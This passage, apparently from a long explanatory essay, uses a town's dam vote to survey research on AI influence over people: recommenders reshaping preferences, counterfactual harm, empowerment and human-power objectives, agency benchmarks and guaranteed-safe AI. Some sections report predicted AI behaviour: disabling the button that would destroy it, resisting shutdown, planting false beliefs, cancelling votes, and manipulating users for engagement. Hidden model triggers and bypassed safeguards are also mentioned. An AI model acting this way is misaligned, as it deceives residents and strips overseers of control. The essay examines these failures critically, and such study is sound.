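The penalised training maximises exactly this sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. The separate rows are more informative. The ordinary recommender satisfied the users it had changed, but those users would have got nothing from it if they had kept their original tastes. Avoiding this reduced engagement by about 30%.

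A company would want to know about such effects before it releases a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they chose, to predict how their tastes would change. Its estimate for the ordinary recommender was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still lower than its estimate for the penalised one. They concede that real users' tastes probably change in more complicated ways, and that the method needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices.

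A random feed is also a questionable substitute for no feed. In the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, random recommendations caused some drift too. The equivalent in the dam vote is the coin toss. Using it as the baseline means treating the result as natural even though half the town saw the alarming wording.

Even a perfect estimate would have a drawback, because natural changes can be bad. If a false rumour is about to frighten the town, an AI that corrects it moves opinion away from its natural course. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. They say that people can reasonably trust natural shifts, but they don't claim that all other changes are bad.

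### Harm compared with a default

An agreement could also forbid the AI to *harm* people, which requires a baseline for each person. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

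To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient under a *default action*, written ā. If the doctor takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,y\big)\,\max\big\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(a,y)\big\}$$

where U is how good the outcome is for the patient, y* is a possible outcome under the default, and U(y*) is its value there. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If survival is worth 1 and no treatment is the default, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3. The second has a harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and a benefit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, which is why survival rates alone can't separate them.

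A harm-averse agent maximises U − λh, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. This can greatly reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

Suppose we say that the alarming wording in the dam vote harms a resident if it frightens someone who would have stayed calm after silence. If each resident has a fixed threshold for alarm, the wording harms 10% of residents and calms nobody. If residents' reactions to the different messages are independent, the wording harms 30% and calms 20%. The share of alarmed residents rises by 10 percentage points in both cases, and we can't determine from any experiment on the town which figure for harm is right.

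The default also determines whether withholding something counts as harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, the natural default is no gift, so she hasn't harmed him. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and withholding them harms him. The town could apply the same reasoning to an AI that stays silent, which most of the other definitions permit. If the agreement requires a daily forecast in plain wording, sending it is the default, and an AI that doesn't send it can harm residents.

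### A default action or a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare outcomes with a default *utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. In their account, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

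The two accounts differ about a doctor who prescribes a medicine exactly as the guidelines recommend, to a patient who then has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. They argue that the obvious default in Richens and colleagues' account is to follow the guidelines. The doctor did just that, so the actual and default outcomes are the same and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues object that the causal account sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for most models, including their own model of drug doses.

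Suppose the AI sends the plain forecast that the agreement requires, the town rejects the dam, and an extremely rare flood destroys fifty houses. On the causal account, the AI may have harmed the town, because the alarming wording would have led the town to build the dam. If the required forecast is the default action, the AI did no harm. A default action seems better for deciding whether the AI broke the agreement, because an AI that did what it promised should not count as breaking it. The causal account might suit a separate clause on compensation.

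Both accounts can identify the AI as a cause even when something else would have had the same effect. Suppose the AI frightens the town, but a newspaper would have printed an equally alarming story if the AI had stayed silent. A simple comparison with silence would show that the AI changed nothing. Beckers and colleagues instead hold some facts fixed when they test for causes. The newspaper in fact printed nothing, and if we keep that fixed and remove the AI's message, the town stays calmer. Richens and colleagues get the same result by ignoring the causal path from the AI to the newspaper. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths freely lets the person who builds the model adjust the answer. The town and the AI could also disagree about which paths to ignore.

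### When the AI changes the judge

All these measures need somebody to judge which outcome is better. Residents whom an AI has taught to love large construction projects will be pleased with their dam, though their former selves might have been horrified. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a *dynamic-reward model*, which has five parts:

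- the possible states of the world;
- the possible *cognitive states* of a person, written θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- the AI's possible actions;
- a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which scores every step as a person in that state would.

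Standard models of AI decisions have a single reward function, so it is clear what makes a policy optimal. Here, a different policy may be optimal under each cognitive state. A model is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every cognitive state the person could reach.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later does nothing, he returns to his former self. The original Bob gives −100 to each round in which the AI shows him such material. The influenced Bob gives it +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both, ten rounds of conspiracy theories have these totals:

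| Who judges | Total |
|---|---|
| The original Bob, for all ten rounds | −1,000 |
| The influenced Bob, for all ten rounds | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each round | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 |

Recommenders trained for long-run engagement use something close to the last row, because they count each click when it happens. With that scoring, the AI breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of models in which the AI can make one permanent change to a person. If the changed person gives higher scores on average in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change, however many points it loses at first. A change that loses 100 points today and gains one extra point a year makes up the loss after a century, which may not be long for a superintelligence.

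### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when people's preferences change.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits any influence that the changed person approves of |
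| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old views, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving on natural change, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the person changes | Often permits little except inaction |
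| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version that the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

An AI that optimizes the initial reward can't raise its score by changing the preferences it is scored against, but it can hold a person to an ambition he no longer wants to pursue. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He hates being a poet once he becomes one, but an AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one.

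The last objective in the table accepts a policy π only if every reachable version of the person finds it at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every } \theta$$

EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. The AI picks a policy that passes, and no other passing policy may be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The original Bob would veto the conspiracy theories, so the AI would have to leave him alone.

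This rule is attractive for an agreement because no version of the town's residents could complain that they were better off without the AI. But the more an AI could change people, the more possible versions of them can veto its actions. A superintelligence might be able to turn residents into people who detest weather forecasts, and those hypothetical people could then veto the storm warning. Because the rule uses inaction as its baseline, it also always allows the AI to stay silent.

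Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They use small invented examples, which are enough to prove that an objective can fail but not to show how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

The formal structure alone may not identify the right judge. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same model can describe stories about which people have opposite intuitions. Bob's numbers could also describe a heavy drinker who hates being steered into a recovery programme and is later grateful for it. Many people would trust the drinker's later judgment but Bob's earlier one, although the scores are identical. The town and the AI would have to name a judge in the agreement, perhaps the residents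 as they were before a particular campaign began, and defend the choice on moral and political grounds.

### After decades of contact

Any baseline without the AI becomes harder to estimate as time passes. Before the first broadcast, the town can ask residents how they feel about the storm and reasonably guess what would happen if the AI said nothing. Thirty years later, many voters will have learned to read with the AI's help, chosen careers in industries it created, and met their spouses through it, and some would not have been born without it.

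The starting state would then be a town that hardly anyone remembers, and restoring it would be a huge intrusion. Stepwise inaction would compare the AI's next action with a sudden withdrawal that the town might not survive. Estimating thirty years of natural drift would require simulating a history that never happened. If the estimate of support for the dam picked up an independent error of about one point each year, the total error after 25 years would typically be about five points, which is as large as the effect of the alarming forecast compared with silence.

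Better data might not be available either. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues hoped that a model of users could predict their behaviour under a new recommender if it was trained on data from many different recommenders. A town with a single AI neighbour has records only of life with that neighbour, and the AI may be the only party able to run the simulation. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means in practice, and they recommend particular caution where it is hardest. After several decades, the town could no longer observe life without the AI, and its residents would be judging the AI by standards it had helped to form.

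## Preserving people's power to act

Measures of power look at what people can still bring about, such as whether a vote against the dam would stop it, regardless of what the AI did or intended. Residents can ask what the town is able to decide today, even though nobody can reconstruct the town that would have existed without the AI.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the best-known measure, *empowerment*, in 2005. It is the greatest mutual information that a person's actions can have with the state of the world some steps later:

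$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\,S' \mid s)$$

Here s is the present state, A is the person's next n actions, and S′ is the state n steps later. The maximum is taken over every way the person could choose among these actions, so empowerment is the channel capacity between the person's actions and the later state. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, a person has zero bits of empowerment if their actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits if they can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states.

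The maximum matters because people may rarely use the one option that changes the result. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), 99 of 100 possible actions have the same result and only the last one leads elsewhere. If someone picks among the actions uniformly at random, their actions share only 0.08 bits of information with the results. Choosing the last action half the time would raise this to one bit, which is the maximum and therefore their empowerment.

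In the dam vote, we can treat the town as a single actor that either approves or rejects the dam.

| What the AI does | The town's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Respects the vote, after either wording or silence | 1 bit |
| Accepts every yes, but overrides one no in ten at random | 0.76 bits |
| Builds the dam whatever the vote | 0 bits |
| Builds the dam exactly when the town rejects it | 1 bit |

Empowerment detects usurpation, even when the AI overrides the town only occasionally. It does not detect persuasion or silence at all, because changing the wording or staying silent affects how people vote but not what follows from the vote.

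The last row shows another gap. An AI that always does the opposite of what the town decides leaves the town with a full bit, because the result still depends on the vote. Residents could get their way by voting against their wishes if they knew about the reversal, but otherwise they would always get the wrong result.

The answer also depends on treating the town as one actor. In a town of ten thousand, a single vote almost never decides anything, so each resident has close to zero bits of empowerment even in an honest election. A clause about individual empowerment would therefore protect almost nothing in this case.

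People can also be wrong about their own power. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, calculated from how the world works, from *subjective* empowerment, calculated from what the person believes. If the AI held a vote every year and secretly ignored it, the town would have zero bits of objective empowerment but one bit of subjective empowerment, so asking residents whether they feel in control would not show whether they are.

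### Choices that don't matter

An AI instructed to maximise empowerment could give people many choices they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with a robot that decides which of a person's controls work. The person has three steps and wants one of four things. The robot can enable either the controls that lead to those four things or a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

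With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the board, and the person then can't reach any of the four goals. With more switches or more steps, the difference can grow without limit.

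The AI could do the same to the town by building the dam regardless of the vote and letting residents choose from 16 colours for it, which would raise their empowerment from one bit to four.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study *goal revelation*, how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. In one of their examples, a person has two possible goals. A working set of controls fulfils the person's goal 90% of the time, while a scrambled set never does. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both sets, because an observer who knows about the scrambling can infer the goal equally well from the wrong result. They conclude that only a measure based on whether people attain their goals can give a guarantee about the power people keep.

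### Counting attainable goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such a measure. In this theory, a goal is a set of states that the person would be content with, such as "no dam stands next year". The AI starts with a list of goals people might have, without needing to know which ones they actually have. For each goal g, it calculates the *capability* C(g), the chance that a person who pursued g would attain it.

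Capability is 1 if the person has attained the goal and 0 if it is out of reach. Otherwise it is the average capability at the next step, multiplied by a number slightly below 1 so that delays count as a loss. The calculation uses the AI's own policy and a model of how people with each goal would behave. Individual power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable measure should meet.

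| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Power depends only on how attainable the goals are and rises with each of them. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which ranks higher. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. | A sum with one term per goal, possibly rescaled |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Terms that grow faster than capability |
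| Delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher | Terms of the form C(g) to the power ζ |
| Power over two unconnected areas of life adds up | The logarithm |

The last step takes a logarithm because power has to add up across unconnected areas of life. If two areas are unconnected, the chance of attaining one goal in each is the product of the two separate chances, so summing over all pairs of goals multiplies the sums for the two areas. The logarithm is the only continuous function, apart from its scale, that turns this multiplication into addition.

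The axioms leave more choice in how to define capability. They require it to be some transformed average of capability at the next step, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest version for what they describe as pragmatic reasons.

If someone can attain any of k goals for certain, and we ignore the discount for delay, each goal contributes 1 to the sum, so individual power is log₂ k bits. The dam vote gives the town log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as its empowerment. The two measures differ when results are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, so four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives zero bits, compared with 1 bit for two certain goals.

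This measure also detects the reversed vote. Residents who want no dam vote against it and get one, so their capability for that goal is zero. Residents who want the dam also have zero capability for their goal.

### Protecting the least powerful

To combine the power of many people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where I with the subscript h is the power of person h, and ξ sets how much weight the least powerful get. The sum grows mainly through people with little power, since each additional bit reduces a person's term by a constant factor. Two axioms lead to this form. Adding an all-powerful person must not change the total, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must increase it.

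The formula can protect an individual's last bit against any gain by others. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain by k people who have one bit each can make up for one person's fall from one bit to zero. With ξ = 4, this protects one person against 15 others. Protecting each resident of a town of ten thousand against all the others would require a ξ of at least 13.3. Choosing ξ is a moral decision that the town and the AI would have to negotiate.

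Heitzig and Potham then combine power over time and over uncertain futures in a similar way. Their axioms leave three formulas at each of these stages, and Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that penalise power that is uneven across time or possible futures. The AI picks its actions at random, with a higher probability for actions with higher totals, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power and an AI that fully maximised it might exploit the gaps.

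### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested their objective in experiments. They predict how an AI pursuing it would behave, partly by proof in very small models and partly by informal argument.

| Situation | Predicted behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People choose from a menu | The AI limits the number of options, because people make more mistakes with long menus | Proof |
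| A person gives an irreversible order | The AI asks for confirmation, once if people err 10% of the time and are fairly patient | Proof |
| People need to plan around the AI | It makes binding commitments | Proof |
| People can pause or destroy the AI | It usually allows the pause but disables the button that would destroy it | Proof |
| The AI divides resources between two people | It generally divides them equally | Argument |
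| False beliefs about each other would help people cooperate | The AI may plant them | Argument |

Much of this would suit a self-governing town. The AI would keep binding commitments and ask before doing anything irreversible. But it would also disable the button that destroys it, because people who rely on its help would permanently lose power if it were destroyed. And it might tell each half of the town that the other half had already agreed to pay for flood defences, if this got everyone to pay.

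Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. A town that wants to govern itself would presumably consider them undesirable. Heitzig and Potham do suggest remedying the false beliefs by penalising the AI for any difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and its own model of that behaviour.

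### Losing options to a helpful AI

An AI could also reduce people's options by doing what they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) observe in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI. An AI that aims for people's approval can solve their hard problems, but leading them to want simpler things may be easier, and doesn't require the AI to lie, disobey or seek power. People may not notice this happening, because psychologists have found that feeling in control is different from being in control.

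Mitelut and colleagues therefore want the AI to have a separate goal of preserving agency, by which they mean that people will still have several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to achieve them. Their proposed AI chooses the action that maximises

$$\text{expected approval} + \sum_i U_i\, f_i'$$

The second part covers the goals of everyone the action affects. The value of goal i after the action is f_i′, which reflects how much the goal contributes to a person's well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. U_i is 1 if the goal has kept or gained value, and it is a penalty factor ζ_i if the goal has lost value.

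Suppose a resident has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 9 and reduces the other to 3. The plain sum rises from 10 to 12. If the reduced goal's value is multiplied by a penalty factor of 0.2, the total is 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 9.6, which is less than the original 10, so the action counts as a loss.

Mitelut and colleagues suggest that the penalty could be so strong that no economic gain would outweigh a loss of agency. Their formula doesn't achieve this, because it multiplies the penalty factor by the goal's remaining value. A goal that disappears completely therefore adds zero to the sum whatever the factor is, and a large enough gain elsewhere makes up for the loss. Penalizing the size of the drop in value would avoid this problem.

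They admit that nobody can calculate how an action would affect everyone's future options, so they propose that the AI instead check its actions against an agreed list of rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

They illustrate the danger with toy simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each action, the person kept using all four over 10,000 steps. They then added an AI that recommended the action it expected the person to value most and slightly raised the value the person placed on it. The AI's influence was 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single action nearly all the time. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value largely prevented this.

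Random pushes tend to cancel out while steady ones add up, which makes the result less surprising. Over 10,000 steps, random pushes of one unit in either direction typically produce a net shift of about 100 units, and a steady push of 1/200 of a unit per step produces a shift of 50. The simulation is built on the assumption that the AI's recommendations change what people value, so it can't show how often this happens.

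It does account for what people want, which empowerment leaves out. The person in the simulation could still pick any of the four actions, so their empowerment stayed at log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but Mitelut and colleagues count a loss because the person stopped wanting three of the actions. A clause based on their idea could therefore cover an AI that spends decades making residents fond of dams. But it might also cover a good teacher whose pupils discover what they like and lose interest in everything else.

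### Training assistants to leave decisions to people

Researchers have tried for years to build assistants that increase a person's empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea to Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, who proposed in 2017 that robots should keep people's empowerment high as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues substituted a simpler measure, the variety of final states a person could reach, and Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues did something similar in 2022. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a version that could handle larger problems. Most of this early work used simple grid worlds or video games.

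*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write programs. These assistants often guess too far ahead, and the programmer then has to find and fix the mistakes. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what the programmer would very probably have written anyway and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

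During training, a language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation of a program. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, which was about 80% in the main simulations and 6% in the study with people. The method doesn't require human ratings.

In simulations on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model standing in for the programmer, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then tested it with 18 people, who each tried two assistants without knowing which was which.

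| | Empower | Untrained model, limited to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

This is fairly good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops sooner. It isn't direct evidence about power, because nobody measured what the participants could bring about with each assistant. The problems were also short competition exercises, and real software may be different.

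This method would create a more basic problem for a town, because a predictable decision can still be important. Ellis and colleagues expect future assistants to recognise when a person would predictably take some action, and to take it for them automatically. If an AI predicted with 95% confidence that the town would reject the dam, it could skip the vote and reject the dam on the town's behalf.

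The mathematics behind the method has the same weakness. It uses *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between what people actually do and the results, without the maximum in the original definition. After the plain forecast, a large town almost certainly rejects the dam. Because its decision hardly varies, the town has close to zero bits of effective empowerment, even though its vote decides whether the dam is built. Under the original definition, it has one full bit.

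### Testing support for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well 25 language models support human agency in conversation. The benchmark covers six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- not manipulating the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

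Language models wrote the 3,000 test messages and scored the answers. In the test for values, a simulated user cares about something unusual, such as palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. An assistant loses points if it steers the user towards money. In the test for learning, a student asks for help but doesn't want to be told the answer, and an assistant that gives the complete solution loses 7 of its 10 points.

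Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models supported it the most on the whole but were the worst at leaving users' values alone. More capable models were not consistently better. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that training models to follow instructions may conflict with supporting agency, since a user who asks an assistant to make a major life decision may be better off if it declines.

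They present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not an objective measure of agency, and acknowledge that people disagree about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. The tests score what an assistant writes, so they can't show whether people who use it for a year end up with more control over their lives or less.

### Helping one person at another's expense

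An AI that increases one person's power can reduce somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager's colleagues then find it harder to meet, although obstructing them is not the assistant's goal.

Yang and colleagues studied this in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues quote a narrower range, 27% to 56%, for the same work.

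The rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective, even in the same layout. Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse, so a capable assistant with a suitable objective might help the user with less damage to others. These are simple simulations in which the bystander follows a fixed policy, whereas real people would complain or adapt.

The method also detects a loss that measures of reachable states can miss. A bystander may still end up in every part of the grid, but only because others decide to clear the way. The equivalent in a town would be residents who usually get the policies they want because the AI happens to favour those policies too.

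An agreement about "human power" would therefore have to specify whose power it covers. If the AI helped farmers upstream build their own dams, it could increase the farmers' power but dry up the town's river, so the town could no longer decide how to use it. Heitzig and Potham's formula limits such trade-offs, but only among people the AI includes in the calculation.

### The AI's opinion of the voters

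Empowerment assumes people can make perfect use of every option. Heitzig and Potham instead model how people really behave, so their measure can detect some persuasion. Suppose the model assumes that a calm town gets the result it wants 95% of the time, and an alarmed town only 80%. With ζ = 2, the town's power is log₂(2 × 0.95²) = 0.85 bits when calm and log₂(2 × 0.80²) = 0.36 bits when alarmed. The measure therefore counts the alarming forecast as a loss of power.

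But the model can also give the AI a reason to cancel the vote. If the town gets the result it wants with probability p, the sum inside the logarithm is 2p². If the AI cancels the vote and always builds the dam, people who want the dam always get what they want and the others never do, so the sum is 1. The vote gives a larger sum only if 2p² is greater than 1, which requires p to be greater than about 71%. An AI that expected voters to choose correctly only 70% of the time could cancel the vote and record a small increase in their power.

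The same reasoning leads the AI to shorten menus, and here the menu has two options. This may be sensible for choosing a breakfast cereal, but for a self-governing town it is close to the worst possible result, because the town's right to decide would depend on the AI's opinion of its judgment. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed model of human behaviour, or by assuming, as in empowerment, that voters can use the options they have. Either way, the measure would no longer reflect the alarming forecast.

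The list of goals causes similar difficulties. If it contains only "dam" and "no dam", an AI that imposes the dam and offers 16 colours leaves the town with zero bits of power. If the list contains "no dam" and a dam in each colour, the same AI increases the town's power from one bit to four. Heitzig and Potham suggest using the general knowledge of human goals in large language models to draw up the list, but warn that an AI could end up with convenient but inaccurate goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a robot can game the choice of goals. The town should therefore write the list itself, although it will probably leave out goals that become important only later.

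### Preserving power or increasing it

Heitzig and Potham mention two ways to use their measure. An AI could try to increase people's power, or it could pursue another aim under the constraint that their power must not fall. Heitzig and Potham analyse only the first, and note that the constraint in the second might be impossible to satisfy. For an agreement, it also matters whether the AI must prevent every fall in power or only avoid causing one.

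| Event | "Increase people's power" | "Don't let it fall" | "Do not reduce it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood threatens the town's roads | The AI has a reason to step in | The AI must step in | The AI may stay out |
| Residents vote to let an engineer decide about all future dams | The AI has a reason to block this | The AI must block it | The AI has no reason to block it |
| Residents want to shut down an AI they rely on | The AI has a reason to resist | The AI must resist | The AI has no reason to resist |

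The first two wordings give the AI a permanent reason to intervene in the town's affairs. Under them, residents couldn't delegate a decision, take a risk or get rid of the AI if this reduced their measured power, even with everyone's consent. "Do not reduce it" is much closer to a promise of non-interference because it concerns only what the AI does.

This wording again needs a baseline, which is easy to choose if an AI overrides a vote, but harder if an AI has run a town's power station for twenty years and is going to stop.

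It also doesn't protect residents who voluntarily hand the AI one routine decision after another until nobody in the town knows how to run anything. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if, at every moment, there were a small chance that it would start acting at random or even against people's power. This would give the AI a reason to keep residents able to manage without it. A treaty could make this a separate duty to keep the town's own engineers and officials in practice, without requiring the AI to increase people's power in general.

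## What a weaker party could check

A duty not to weaken the town's government is of little use if the town can't tell when the AI has broken it. The AI's word is poor evidence, since an AI that would break the agreement would probably also lie about it. For each definition, the town has to know what evidence would reveal a breach and who has it.

| Definition | Evidence of a breach | Who has it | Could the town trust it? |
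|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, for a computer | Two runs that differ only in the AI's commands | Whoever controls the computer | Yes, if the town controls it |
| Limits on permitted channels | A record of what passed through the gate, and signs of traffic elsewhere | The town for the gate, perhaps nobody for the rest | For the gate only |
| Infiltration | The complete state of the residents and their surroundings | Nobody | No |
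| Incentives to influence people | The AI's training code, rewards and data | The AI or its developer | Only if inspectors watched the training |
| Manipulation and deception | What the AI believed and intended | The AI | Hardly |
| Harm or influence beyond a baseline | What residents would have done otherwise | Nobody, though experiments reveal averages | In part |
| Loss of power | Whether the town's decisions take effect | The town | Mostly |

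The town could check for breaches that nobody can see directly by asking for a proof about a machine, running an experiment on voters, or trying to infer the AI's motives from its conduct.

### Proofs and what they rest on

Proofs suit a weaker party because checking one takes much less skill than finding one. A small program can check a proof of many thousands of lines, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. The town could even let the AI prove that its own commands don't affect the vote-counting machine, because the program would reject a proof with a gap in it. With most other evidence, the town would have to trust the AI in order to use its abilities.

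The town still has to understand the theorem. Suppose the AI proves that none of its commands can alter a stored vote. A machine could satisfy this theorem and still announce the wrong winner, because the announced total isn't a stored vote. Somebody would have to notice the omission. A very capable AI could presumably write a theorem whose weakness nobody would spot, so the town should write the theorem itself and leave only the proof to the AI.

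A theorem about a program also helps only if the polling station runs that program, so inspectors would have to compare the program in the machine with the one in the proof. They couldn't rely on the machine to report its own contents, because the AI might have altered the part that does the reporting. They could read the memory with separate equipment, but then they would have to know who built it.

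The chip must also work as described. The seL4 proof assumes the hardware is correct, and an AI that designed or manufactured the chips could exploit this. For an election, the town can avoid most of these problems by counting paper ballots by hand.

### Guarantees about effects on people

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such guarantees from software to an AI's effects on the world. Dalrymple is the davidad who hoped to keep AIs from crossing people's boundaries. The scheme has three parts:

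- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings and how uncertain this is;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If neither is available, it may be an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable as the verifier does more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues think a society should ideally choose the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

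The paper argues that tests alone can't give this much assurance. Testers can miss a serious fault, and someone could use cryptography to hide a trigger in a model so that the trigger is very hard to find. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The paper compares this with early bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

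In the dam vote, the specification might be "no wording may raise support for the dam more than 5 points above the plain forecast". Suppose the world model predicts that the alarming wording would alarm 30% of residents. Support would then be 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 45%, exactly 5 points above the plain forecast, so the verifier would approve the wording. The wording actually alarms 60% of residents and raises support by 20 points. The proof is valid, but it relies on the world model's incorrect prediction.

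Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all relevant effects and, if feasible, to overestimate them rather than underestimate them. A more cautious model might predict that the alarming wording would alarm between 20% and 70% of residents, and so predict support of between 40% and 65%. The verifier would then rightly reject the wording. But a model this cautious would probably also reject many harmless messages, and somebody would still have to know that 70% is a high enough upper limit.

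More recent work has the same difficulty. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as programs, which a computer can verify against declared rules. Any remaining error is then in the specification or in perception, meaning how the program's symbols correspond to real things. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through memory, planning or feedback and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AIs learn models that can be formally analyzed, but presents this as a vision for future systems.

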